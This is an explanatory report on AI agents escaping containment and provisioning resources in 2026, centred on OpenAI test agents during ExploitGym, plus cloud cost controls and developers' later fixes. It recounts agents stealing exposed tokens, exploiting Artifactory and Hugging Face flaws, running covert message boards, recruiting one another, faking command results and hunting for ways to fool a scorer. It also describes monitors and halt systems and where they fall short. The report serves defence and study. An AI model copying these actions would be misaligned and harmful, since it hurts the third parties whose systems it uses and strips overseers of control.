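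An agent with its own cloud credentials can bypass any control that sits between it and its tools by calling AWS directly. Logan Kelly, whose company Waxell sells such a control, acknowledges this. Waxell's budget policy counts only model use, not the cloud bill.

### Are the existing controls enough?

According to Schmidt and InfoQ, operators could have prevented both the DN42 bill and the Bedrock theft by setting up controls that AWS already offered. Schmidt would block expensive servers with service control policies, catch the rest with creation alerts, and keep budgets and anomaly detection as a backup.

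This argument is convincing for the DN42 case. Either a denial or a modest quota would have blocked the agent's first server, and the agent would have had to ask for help or find a smaller design. The argument is weaker for the Bedrock theft, where the attackers could have used whichever model the keys allowed.

Critics of this view first object that budget actions can take effect too late. In a discussion that InfoQ reported, one engineer calculated that a thief could spend the entire $14,000 in the hours before a budget action took effect, so even a customer who set up every budget tool correctly might have received the full bill. Schmidt's advice does not depend on budgets being fast, but many customers set up only a budget, and the name suggests more protection than the tool provides.

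A second complaint is that the safe settings are not the defaults. A three-person agency with a $15 bill is unlikely to run an organisation of separate accounts with its own SCPs. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes widely about AI, argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026) that every service charging by use should have a hard cap unless the customer deliberately removes it. His reason is that agents can now easily create things that cost money, often while their users are asleep.

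The traditional objection to a hard cap is that it can take down a working business. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023) warns that customers lose service when the system reaches its limit, and that the right limit is hard to choose. A shop that goes viral might exceed its cap on its best day of the year. Willison expects that most businesses would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. Some evidence for this comes from the hosting company Vercel, which made pausing live sites at the spending limit its default after customer feedback (*Spend Management now pauses production deployments by default*).

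Much of this disagreement disappears if the agent has its own account. A cap that would be too risky on an account running a shop is harmless on one that contains only an agent's experiments. Default caps on new accounts would protect the people least likely to configure anything, and established businesses could remove the caps. Agents that manage live systems are a harder case, because the servers they work on also serve customers.

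A spending cap cannot protect against a resource that is both cheap and dangerous. A two-processor server costs about $65 a month at the prices above, and smaller ones cost much less. With an administrator's role, such a server can delete a company's backups. It could also keep open a tunnel like the one attributed to ROME, or run a sub-agent nobody knows about. For resources like these, permissions and creation alerts matter more than any budget. Logan Kelly makes the related point that denials and quotas are ceilings set in advance, so they cannot take account of what a particular run has already spent.

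### A worked set-up for one agent

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to test its software on rented servers. The tests need at most four servers with two processors each, for up to two hours. The set-up below uses AWS and follows the general advice from InfoQ and Convective, with additions to cover the gaps described above.

The company first creates a separate account within its organisation, used only for the agent. All costs in that account therefore come from the agent or its descendants, and the company can shut down everything in it without affecting customers. The agent signs in through a role whose credentials expire after an hour. It has no stored keys, and its container has no access to anyone else's.

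An SCP then denies everything except the few services the tests require, and limits those to one Region and two small server types. It also blocks long-term purchases, new users, new access keys, requests for higher quotas and attempts to switch off the event log. Servers have less authority than the agent that starts them, because the only role the agent can pass to them can read the test files and write results but cannot create anything else.

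The account's quota allows eight processors. At about 4.5 cents per processor per hour, the servers can cost at most 36 cents an hour, or $8.62 a day. If every other control failed and the agent used its whole quota for a 30-day month, the servers would cost about $258.50, which is what the DN42 agent's five servers should have cost for a single day.

Each new server triggers a message to the engineer on duty with the server's type and role. This is practical because only a handful of new servers should start in the account each day. A fifth server, or one started at an unexpected time, also triggers an automatic shutdown.

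Servers also expire automatically. Every 15 minutes, a function outside the agent's account looks for servers more than two hours old and terminates them. It uses the launch time AWS records, because the agent could write any expiry date on a label. The agent has no permission to change the function or the role the function uses. Under normal conditions, a full set of forgotten servers would last at most two and a quarter hours and cost about 81 cents. The function also removes disks and other leftovers, because AWS keeps charging for some of them after a server is gone.

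The company adds a $50 monthly budget with an automatic denial, mainly to catch unexpected costs. It pays for the agent's model use from a prepaid balance with automatic top-ups off.

Network traffic needs a separate limit, because the processor quota does not cover it. A server sending data at 1 Gbps sends 450 GB an hour. At nine cents per gigabyte, a common AWS price for traffic to the internet, that costs about $40 an hour, more than a hundred times as much as all eight processors. The company therefore blocks outgoing connections from the servers and the agent's container, except to a short list of addresses the tests need. This rule also makes it harder for the agent to obtain compute from another provider, where none of the account's denials, quotas or alerts would apply.

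## May to July 2026: OpenAI's test agents create resources outside their sandbox

Quotas and permissions limit what an agent can do with the account its operator gave it. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing used other people's accounts and servers instead. They put relay applications on Hugging Face, took over a container on the cloud service Modal, and created pods in clusters connected to Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own cloud.

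Most of the evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and why, using transcripts from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

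### A package store with internet access

Each agent ran in its own container, and many had no direct internet access. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own servers, and it could reach the internet to download packages. Many agents shared a single login to it. Some workloads could also view web pages through a controlled service called WebCache.

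On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own, using the package store as a message board. The shared login allowed them to write files, so they did not need a security flaw to do this.

Agents had to exploit a flaw to reach the internet through Artifactory. By 26 May they had found one, a server-side request forgery vulnerability, which lets an attacker make a server send requests that the attacker could not send directly.

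### The relay applications of 26 May

Also on 26 May, agents in another workload used WebCache to look for a missing file. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed on the internet. Hugging Face lets users host small web applications, and at 20:49 UTC the agents used one token to deploy a relay, an application that forwarded web requests. It was working by 20:53, and a minute later agents were searching Google through it. At 21:08 they used a second person's account to deploy another relay, sending the deployment request through the first.

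The agents used the found-key route described in the first section. Hugging Face's hosting worked as designed, and its records presumably list both applications under the names of the users whose tokens the agents had taken. OpenAI does not say how long the relays ran or who removed them. It has found no evidence connecting them to the July attack.

### The June break-in and the rebuilt message board

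On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens. This gave them administrator rights, and within 25 minutes they created two administrator accounts. They later installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the Artifactory server. The accounts and plug-ins did not depend on the container of the agent that made them, so other agents could use them after that agent's run ended.

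Heavy traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, fixed the flaw and brought up a rebuilt copy on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website again by a different route through Artifactory. By that evening they had a new message board.

### Modal and Hugging Face, 9 to 13 July

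The July agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. A successful attack reveals a hidden piece of text called a flag. Many agents got stuck and began looking for solutions elsewhere.

On 9 July one of OpenAI's test agents found an application that a Modal customer was using to run CyberGym, a related test. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the customer had designed the application to run code submitted by anyone on the internet and put it at a public address without a login. Agents ran their first command there at 08:30 and had full interactive control of the container by 20:16. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later corrected its account to say that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised.

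The container gave the agents much freer internet access than their sandboxes did. The agents shared the container as a relay and a base for attacking Hugging Face. They also found credentials online for an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and used the account to store files, stolen credentials and attack code.

On 10 July an agent found 14 more exposed Hugging Face credentials, all of which could be used to upload data. The next day agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's processing software, first to read secrets from a server and then to run commands. They eventually ran code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets. One agent wrote a control program that ran on these workers and checked for new commands every five seconds, so other agents could use it too.

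According to OpenAI, early on 12 July agents created a pod in one cluster connected to Hugging Face and, soon afterwards, another in a second cluster. The first was a privileged pod with access to the host machine's files. Such a pod may use very little computing power, but whoever controls it can read and change other data on the host. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from running code on a single worker to having administrator or machine-level access in several clusters.

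On 13 July they also proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The proposal triggered an automatic job that ran their code using compute from Hugging Face's own build system. It was closed without reaching any live software.

Hugging Face locked the agents out that day and contacted Modal, which cut off their access to the customer's container. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs roughly 17,600 actions over the five days, 7,677 of them on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

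### Pods and load balancers in OpenAI's cloud, 19 July

Six days later, other agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some ran on a different unreleased model. They found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used these to issue themselves new administrator credentials. The earlier agents' tests may have been over by then.

Agents also used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get out of an Artifactory container and onto the machine running it. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters. At 16:35 UTC they created a privileged pod that failed to attach a copy of a server's disk, and a second pod succeeded shortly afterwards. They used other credentials they had found to create load balancers with public addresses in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI says these potentially exposed a limited part of its internal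 test infrastructure to internet traffic.

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders shut down six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI's timeline also records that agent-created pods and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, but it doesn't identify who deleted them. Either that deletion missed some pods or agents created more afterwards.

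The table sets out how long the main resources lasted, as far as the reports allow.

| Resource | Whose account or system | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two relay applications | Hugging Face users | 26 May | Not stated |
| Two Artifactory administrator accounts | OpenAI | 26 June | 5 July, when OpenAI took the server offline |
| Control of a container | A Modal customer | 9 July | 13 July |
| Outside file storage | A user of an unnamed company | 9 July | OpenAI arranged removal of the files after the 19 July alert |
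| Two pods | Clusters connected to Hugging Face | 12 July | Not stated, but Hugging Face reported rebuilding the compromised machines by 16 July |
| Privileged pods | OpenAI | 19 July | 19 to 20 July |
| Public load balancers | OpenAI | 19 July | Not stated |

### How long the warnings went unanswered

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before Hugging Face did.

| Sign | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
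| Late May: an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board's existence or importance | About six weeks until the rebuild happened to erase the board |
| 27 June: a security tool reported an agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test need not stop | Eight days until OpenAI took Artifactory offline |
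| Late 4 July: Artifactory crashed | OpenAI found the administrator accounts and took the server offline | About a day |
| 8 July: agents regained internet access | OpenAI describes no alert at the time | Eleven and a half days until the alert of 19 July |
| 19 July, 12:03: a security tool reported unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identities | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests at 17:37 | Five and a half hours |

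Better detection would have helped most between 8 and 19 July. In late May and on 27 June, people noticed the activity but made the wrong decision about how to respond. The 27 June decision is especially hard to excuse because the staff on call knew that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other systems. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

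During the last and shortest delay, which began with the 12:03 alert, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store, took control of the machine running their container, and created the pods. At 16:48 they also created an administrator account, which lasted about eight hours. Stopping the tests within an hour of the alert could have prevented all of this, but OpenAI first had to work out what the alert meant, and it did not yet have a tool for halting every run of a given test at once.

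It also took OpenAI several days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials that its internal investigation had found. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

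An investigator at Hugging Face could see what the intruders did but not who had launched them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them to the attack. Although both companies had detailed logs, someone had to compare credentials, server names and account names to trace the activity to the agents.

### A group that grew by recruitment

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the Codex case.

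OpenAI had launched all of these agents itself. For the July tests, it started tens of thousands, each with its own task and budget, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. They met through Artifactory and recruited each other. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. That agent appointed some others as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks.

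The group therefore did not grow by spawning. Every agent was at the top of its own tree, so the limits on sub-agents described earlier, such as caps on nesting depth or number of children, would not have kept the group small. Individual budgets also became less of a limit when the agent that founded the main board later passed its notes to one with the same task and a much larger budget, which continued the work. A shared spending cap might not have helped either, since OpenAI had chosen to pay for all these runs. Preventing the agents from writing anything that others could read would have done more to keep them apart.

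Some agents set up scripts in their containers to send information about the scoring program to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. Most attempts failed or revealed little, but on 11 July one script sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. An agent could thus contribute to the group after its session had ended, if its container stayed up long enough.

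The incident also falls well short of autonomous replication. OpenAI reports that its agents set up relays, scripts, storage and pods elsewhere. None of these was a running copy of a model, and the agents still depended on OpenAI's machines to choose their next steps. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but do not know which. The attack continued into the next day with far fewer agents. Stopping the agents clearly slowed it, even though some of their tools were still running on other people's servers.

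METR judged in the spring that agents could probably start a small rogue deployment but not defend one against a determined shutdown. The July events support the first claim but are a poor test of the second, because for most of the period nobody at OpenAI was trying to shut the agents down.

### Why a quota on the agents' account would not have helped

A quota counts what one account holds, and these agents mostly used other people's accounts, so OpenAI could have set each agent's cloud quota to zero without affecting any of the activity described here. The May relays ran under Hugging Face users' names. The Modal container belonged to the customer, who would presumably have received any charge for the agents' use. The pods of 12 July used capacity in clusters connected to Hugging Face.

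The pods and load balancers the agents created on 19 July were in OpenAI's own cloud, so a company-wide quota could in principle have blocked them. But a quota large enough for OpenAI's research would easily have had room for a few more pods. The agents also used credentials belonging to other parts of the system, so a limit tied to the agents' own identities would not have counted these resources.

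Rules about what anyone may create are a better fit. Hugging Face responded with stricter admission controls, which filter requests to a cluster, and OpenAI blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. Such rules can block a dangerous resource regardless of its cost or whose key was used to request it, as long as the intruder cannot change the rules.

### Why the agents went so far

OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). Wijk and colleagues cite a higher figure from ExploitGym's creators, who estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended weakness. The two figures may differ because OpenAI's scoring did not check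 which weakness an agent had used.

That gap in the scoring made the attack unnecessary, because the agents could have passed by calculating the flags and submitting them without solving the tasks. They had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the main board. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to fool it. Many hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked.

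An AI model reviewed the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, and 66 as having a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, most of the agents sought access to more systems as a way to pass a test.

OpenAI had also trained the unreleased model to keep working on hard problems, which made it unusually persistent. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Some training tasks were accidentally broken or impossible, and the model sometimes earned a reward for getting around the obstacle by tampering with its surroundings. Such probing became more common over the course of one training run that OpenAI examined.

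OpenAI had also trained its models to work together, using an official tool for delegating tasks and exchanging messages. It believes they generalised from this and looked for other ways to communicate when the tool was missing. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The research model had also been in training while the first message board existed. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the messages, but the model might already have learned from using them.

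These explanations are plausible and consistent with each other, but most of the evidence for them is a correlation within OpenAI's own records. OpenAI does not report running the same test without the impossible tasks, or with a model that had never trained on collaboration. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. So the bare test set-up probably mattered a great deal too, and the behaviour was not a fixed trait of the models.

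Few agents held back on ethical grounds. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some declined to join. One had a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers and chose not to do either, but it kept investigating with other stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human and none tried, so an operator cannot count on one agent in a group to report the others.

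### What the two reports cannot settle

OpenAI investigated itself, although it brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. Its report describes the order of events in detail but gives much less detail about how long they lasted. It also gives no figure for the computing power the agents used on other people's systems.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones they had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates to be covered and could remove non-public information from the report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except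 where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their substantive claims.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. They caught the model making errors and adopting the perspective of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts also contained command results that the agents had faked. The fakes that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to notice. The broad account of the July attack is fairly reliable because Hugging Face reconstructed its side from its own logs.

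The outside investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week. It did not examine the May relay applications or the pods and load balancers of 19 July, so OpenAI's is the only public account of those.

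## Since July 2026: how developers changed containment, and whether it is enough

OpenAI's August report on the attack includes a plan to prevent another, and Anthropic changed its own tests in the following months. The new measures make it much harder for an agent under test to start anything elsewhere. They are less effective against what an agent has already started. Agents doing ordinary work also often still need the internet.

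### OpenAI's plan of action

On 9 July two of OpenAI's test agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The second then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory, the package store, which had its own connection.

The plan assumes that any single barrier may fail like this. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two independent sets of network controls surround that code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster, so an agent that defeats the first must still get past the second. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through, say, a shared service. They can use only a controlled service that supplies stored web content.

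OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing services like Artifactory, after a narrower fix failed. In early July it withdrew the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and limited the kinds of requests agents could send, but agents soon rebuilt their message board by putting messages in folder names.

Other controls should stop a workload, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network boundary or opening a new path out. OpenAI separately blocked the creation of load balancers with public addresses, after agents set some up in its cloud on 19 July. It is also building tools that will let responders halt a whole class of tests at once, selected by workload, agent or task.

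| Change | Effect on a resource the agent tries to start | Effect on one already running |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Make it harder to take credentials from the host machine | None |
| Two layers of network isolation | Block requests to outside providers | Cut the agent's connection to it, but leave it running |
| Bar on altering the network boundary | Stops the agent opening its own route to a provider | None |
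| Block on public load balancers | Prevents one type of resource in OpenAI's cloud | None |
| Monitoring of permissions and control-plane activity | Can alert staff to a new resource in OpenAI's cloud | Can help staff find it |
| Halting a class of tests | Stops those agents from requesting more | Leaves it running |

Only the load-balancer block and the control-plane monitoring deal directly with self-provisioned resources. The network controls probably matter more, because an agent that cannot reach a provider cannot obtain anything from it. If they had been in place and had worked, they would have prevented the relays in May, the use of the Modal customer's container and the pods in clusters connected to Hugging Face. The pods of 19 July are harder to prevent, because agents created them inside OpenAI's own network with stolen credentials. That would require a firm barrier between the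 sandbox and the cluster, and strict rules about who can create a privileged pod.

The plan also expands monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff had noticed warning signs in May and June but let the tests continue, so OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. It now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the safeguards use about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity they monitor. Outside testers have since found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

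### Offline training and the 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes the safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It does not think alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm on its own.

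OpenAI therefore trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network and cloud boundary cuts off the whole cluster. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that these models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across isolated tasks. Finding such flaws in tests is better than finding them in another attack, but the results also suggest that more remain.

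On 20 September, during real training, an agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. The system now stops a job automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

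OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop model output in all research workloads that generate it, within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay occurs because the system temporarily stores the results of its permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room goes down, model output also stops.

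Making the halt itself faster would now make very little difference, because even 35 seconds is short compared with the time people take to decide. At the average rate of 11 July, the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, the agents would take about three more actions in 35 seconds and about 800 in two and a half hours.

### What a halt leaves running

Stopping a model's output does not delete a server, revoke a key or close an account. How it affects a sub-agent depends on whether the sub-agent needs that model to choose its next step.

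A sub-agent that runs on OpenAI's research infrastructure stops with its parent, even if nobody knew it existed. This is a large improvement on the stop button in the price-feed example, which ended only one session. It would also have worked in July, when the attacking agents depended on OpenAI's machines to run their models.

A relay or public load balancer stays up until somebody removes it. The control program at Hugging Face would also have kept checking for commands after a halt, and another agent could then have used it.

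A program with fixed steps, such as the price feed, also keeps running and adding to the bill. A sub-agent that uses another company's model could choose new actions as well. The September agent only asked an outside chatbot for help, but OpenAI could not have stopped that chatbot.

After a halt, someone needs to find whatever the agents created and have the authority to delete it. OpenAI can search its own cloud's control-plane records, but for resources elsewhere it needs the other company's help. An operator could reduce this dependence by making servers shut down automatically unless a trusted system renews them. Control Room applies the same principle to model output, which it stops when it cannot confirm permission.

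This problem matters more once OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work. The model then runs outside the isolated environment and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI still monitors all the model's output, but otherwise relies more on alignment and on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. An employee's agent may legitimately create cloud resources, and cutting it off from the network, the strongest protection during research, would prevent much of its work.

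### Anthropic's containment and its suspension of internet access

In an account published in May 2026 and updated in October, Anthropic recommends first limiting what an agent can reach, and then steering the model's behaviour. It describes a different design for each of three products, chosen partly according to how well the typical user can supervise an agent.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, where an optional sandbox lets it write only in the project folder and blocks network access by default. This sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cowork serves people who may not be able to judge a shell command, so it runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders they choose.

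Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox limits shell commands and any processes they start. The limits do not apply to MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. Cowork runs local MCP servers outside its virtual machine because they were brittle and hard to audit inside it. If an MCP server can create cloud resources, the sandbox will not stop Claude from asking it to do so.

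Anthropic's fix for the Cowork leak described in the first section is more useful against unwanted provisioning. A proxy inside the virtual machine now checks requests to Anthropic's servers and allows only those carrying that machine's session token. An operator could put a similar proxy in front of a cloud provider's control plane. An agent that found somebody else's key could not use it there, but the proxy would not limit what the agent did with its own key.

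Anthropic's internal tests had weaker boundaries. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes how Claude models reached the internet while working with outside companies' test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company responded with real-time monitoring, hardened sandboxes and stricter training controls. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

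The suspension makes it much harder for Claude to obtain outside resources during those tests. It also makes the tests less like ordinary use, so Anthropic may learn less about how Claude behaves when it has access.

### KVM-Agent, a design for small teams

A university group cannot build its own Control Room. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) presents a free alternative, KVM-Agent, which automates most of the setup of an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine for coding agents. The agents have full administrator rights inside the virtual machine, so they can install whatever they need. The user keeps control of the host computer and can delete the virtual machine and build another.

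The design assumes that an agent or an attacker may take over the virtual machine completely. Account passwords, recovery codes and billing settings therefore stay on the host or another trusted computer. The virtual machine receives only the tokens it needs to use a service, preferably short-lived ones with few permissions. Nagashima recommends a subscription with no paid overages, or API access with a hard spending cap, and warns that the credentials inside the virtual machine must not permit changes to that cap.

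That advice would have helped in the Codex case, where the agent found a metered key in a settings file. But the software doesn't enforce Nagashima's rule of one project per machine, so a careless user could put several projects and all their keys on one machine.

KVM-Agent can also spread work across computers. An agent in a main virtual machine sends jobs to worker machines, where it has administrator rights too. These workers are easier to contain than rented servers because the user owns the physical computers and holds the recovery keys. The user should set network rules that stop workers from opening connections to the main machine.

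The design offers much less protection for resources outside those computers. Internet access is on by default, and an agent with administrator rights can switch off the firewall inside its own machine. The user can impose network rules from the host, but has to configure them. Deleting the virtual machine would not delete a server the agent had rented elsewhere or, as Nagashima notes, revoke stolen tokens. An investigator could not fully trust the machine's records, because the agent could have altered them.

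Nagashima's team has used KVM-Agent in four projects and found the upkeep manageable. The team has not yet tested the host and network controls against a fully compromised machine. The design is a sensible way to protect a researcher's laptop from a coding agent's mistakes, but there is little evidence that it would contain a capable agent that is trying to escape.

### Can better engineering solve the problem?

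Many of the failures in 2026 had mundane causes. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, found that in most of the cases it collected, the agent used network access that somebody had provided deliberately or left open by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox. In one case, a consumer's agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking through a service that did not check who was making the request.

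Anthropic's experience suggests that careful engineering, with mature tools and correct configuration, could prevent a large share of incidents. Established isolation software held up across its three products, and the failures came from components the company had built around it. Anthropic also traced the internet access in its July incidents to a misconfigured test environment.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mostly tries to assess other people's arguments. He criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory in July without patching a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks and that ordinary maintenance would have fixed. But he also points out that the agents had first reached the internet through previously unknown flaws that had no patch. He notes similar incidents at Anthropic and Google, and counts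 OpenAI's September case as evidence that agents are still escaping.

Virtual machines may not be as strong a barrier as these designs assume. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits, in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain such a model. A virtual display gave the model more to attack. KVM-Agent's machines have a graphical desktop, and Nagashima lists the display among the parts an attacker could target. The test used a model with strong hacking skills, so the result matters less for someone using a weaker coding agent.

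Misconfiguration explains how the agents got access, but not why they misused it. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this case and the company's own three incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

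Better engineering could probably have prevented most of the known incidents. It's less clear whether better engineering can contain future models, which will be better at finding flaws that engineers have missed. Running tests offline avoids much of this problem, but most commercial agents would be of little use without an internet connection.

### Training and instructing models to stay in bounds

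Some developers hope to make agents less likely to try to leave a sandbox. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave ExploitGym agents its production software and instructions, which encourage them to stay within bounds. This produced the hundredfold fall in infrastructure attacks described earlier. OpenAI also found that Codex's auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

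These measures take little effort and have large effects. But the effects come from instructions, software and review, so they are not evidence that training alone would have stopped the attack. OpenAI had also left these safeguards off during ExploitGym to measure what the models could do. Developers will still want to run such tests, so some of the most dangerous work will take place with the fewest restraints on the model.

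Some evidence also supports training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was instructed to post only to Slack but spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post a result on GitHub. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, though OpenAI does not quantify the improvement.

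OpenAI also added a monitor that follows a whole session, and replayed some of the tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model started a second Codex session with its safety checks switched off. In another, it could not find a resource it had been using, so it explored other running machines under its user's name and tried to enter some belonging to colleagues. For containment, both actions look more serious than OpenAI's rating suggests, because they gave the model, or could have given it, ways to work outside the limits on its original session.

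*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something that would help outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but after doing so they went on to misbehave much less often than earlier models did.

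O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried three remedies. They told the model about the sandbox and its rules, gave it tools to view and report weaknesses, and used auto mode, which checks actions before they run. Simple measures like these made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often.

Even the best result, a 96% reduction, leaves a problem at large scale. If a model reaches outside its containment in 20% of cases, that reduction lowers the rate to 0.8%. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem, and at that rate 80 of them would reach outside. The real number should be lower, because Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting. But one agent can share what it finds with all the others, as happened in July, so containment can fail even if only a few agents reach outside.

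### Ajeya Cotra's warning

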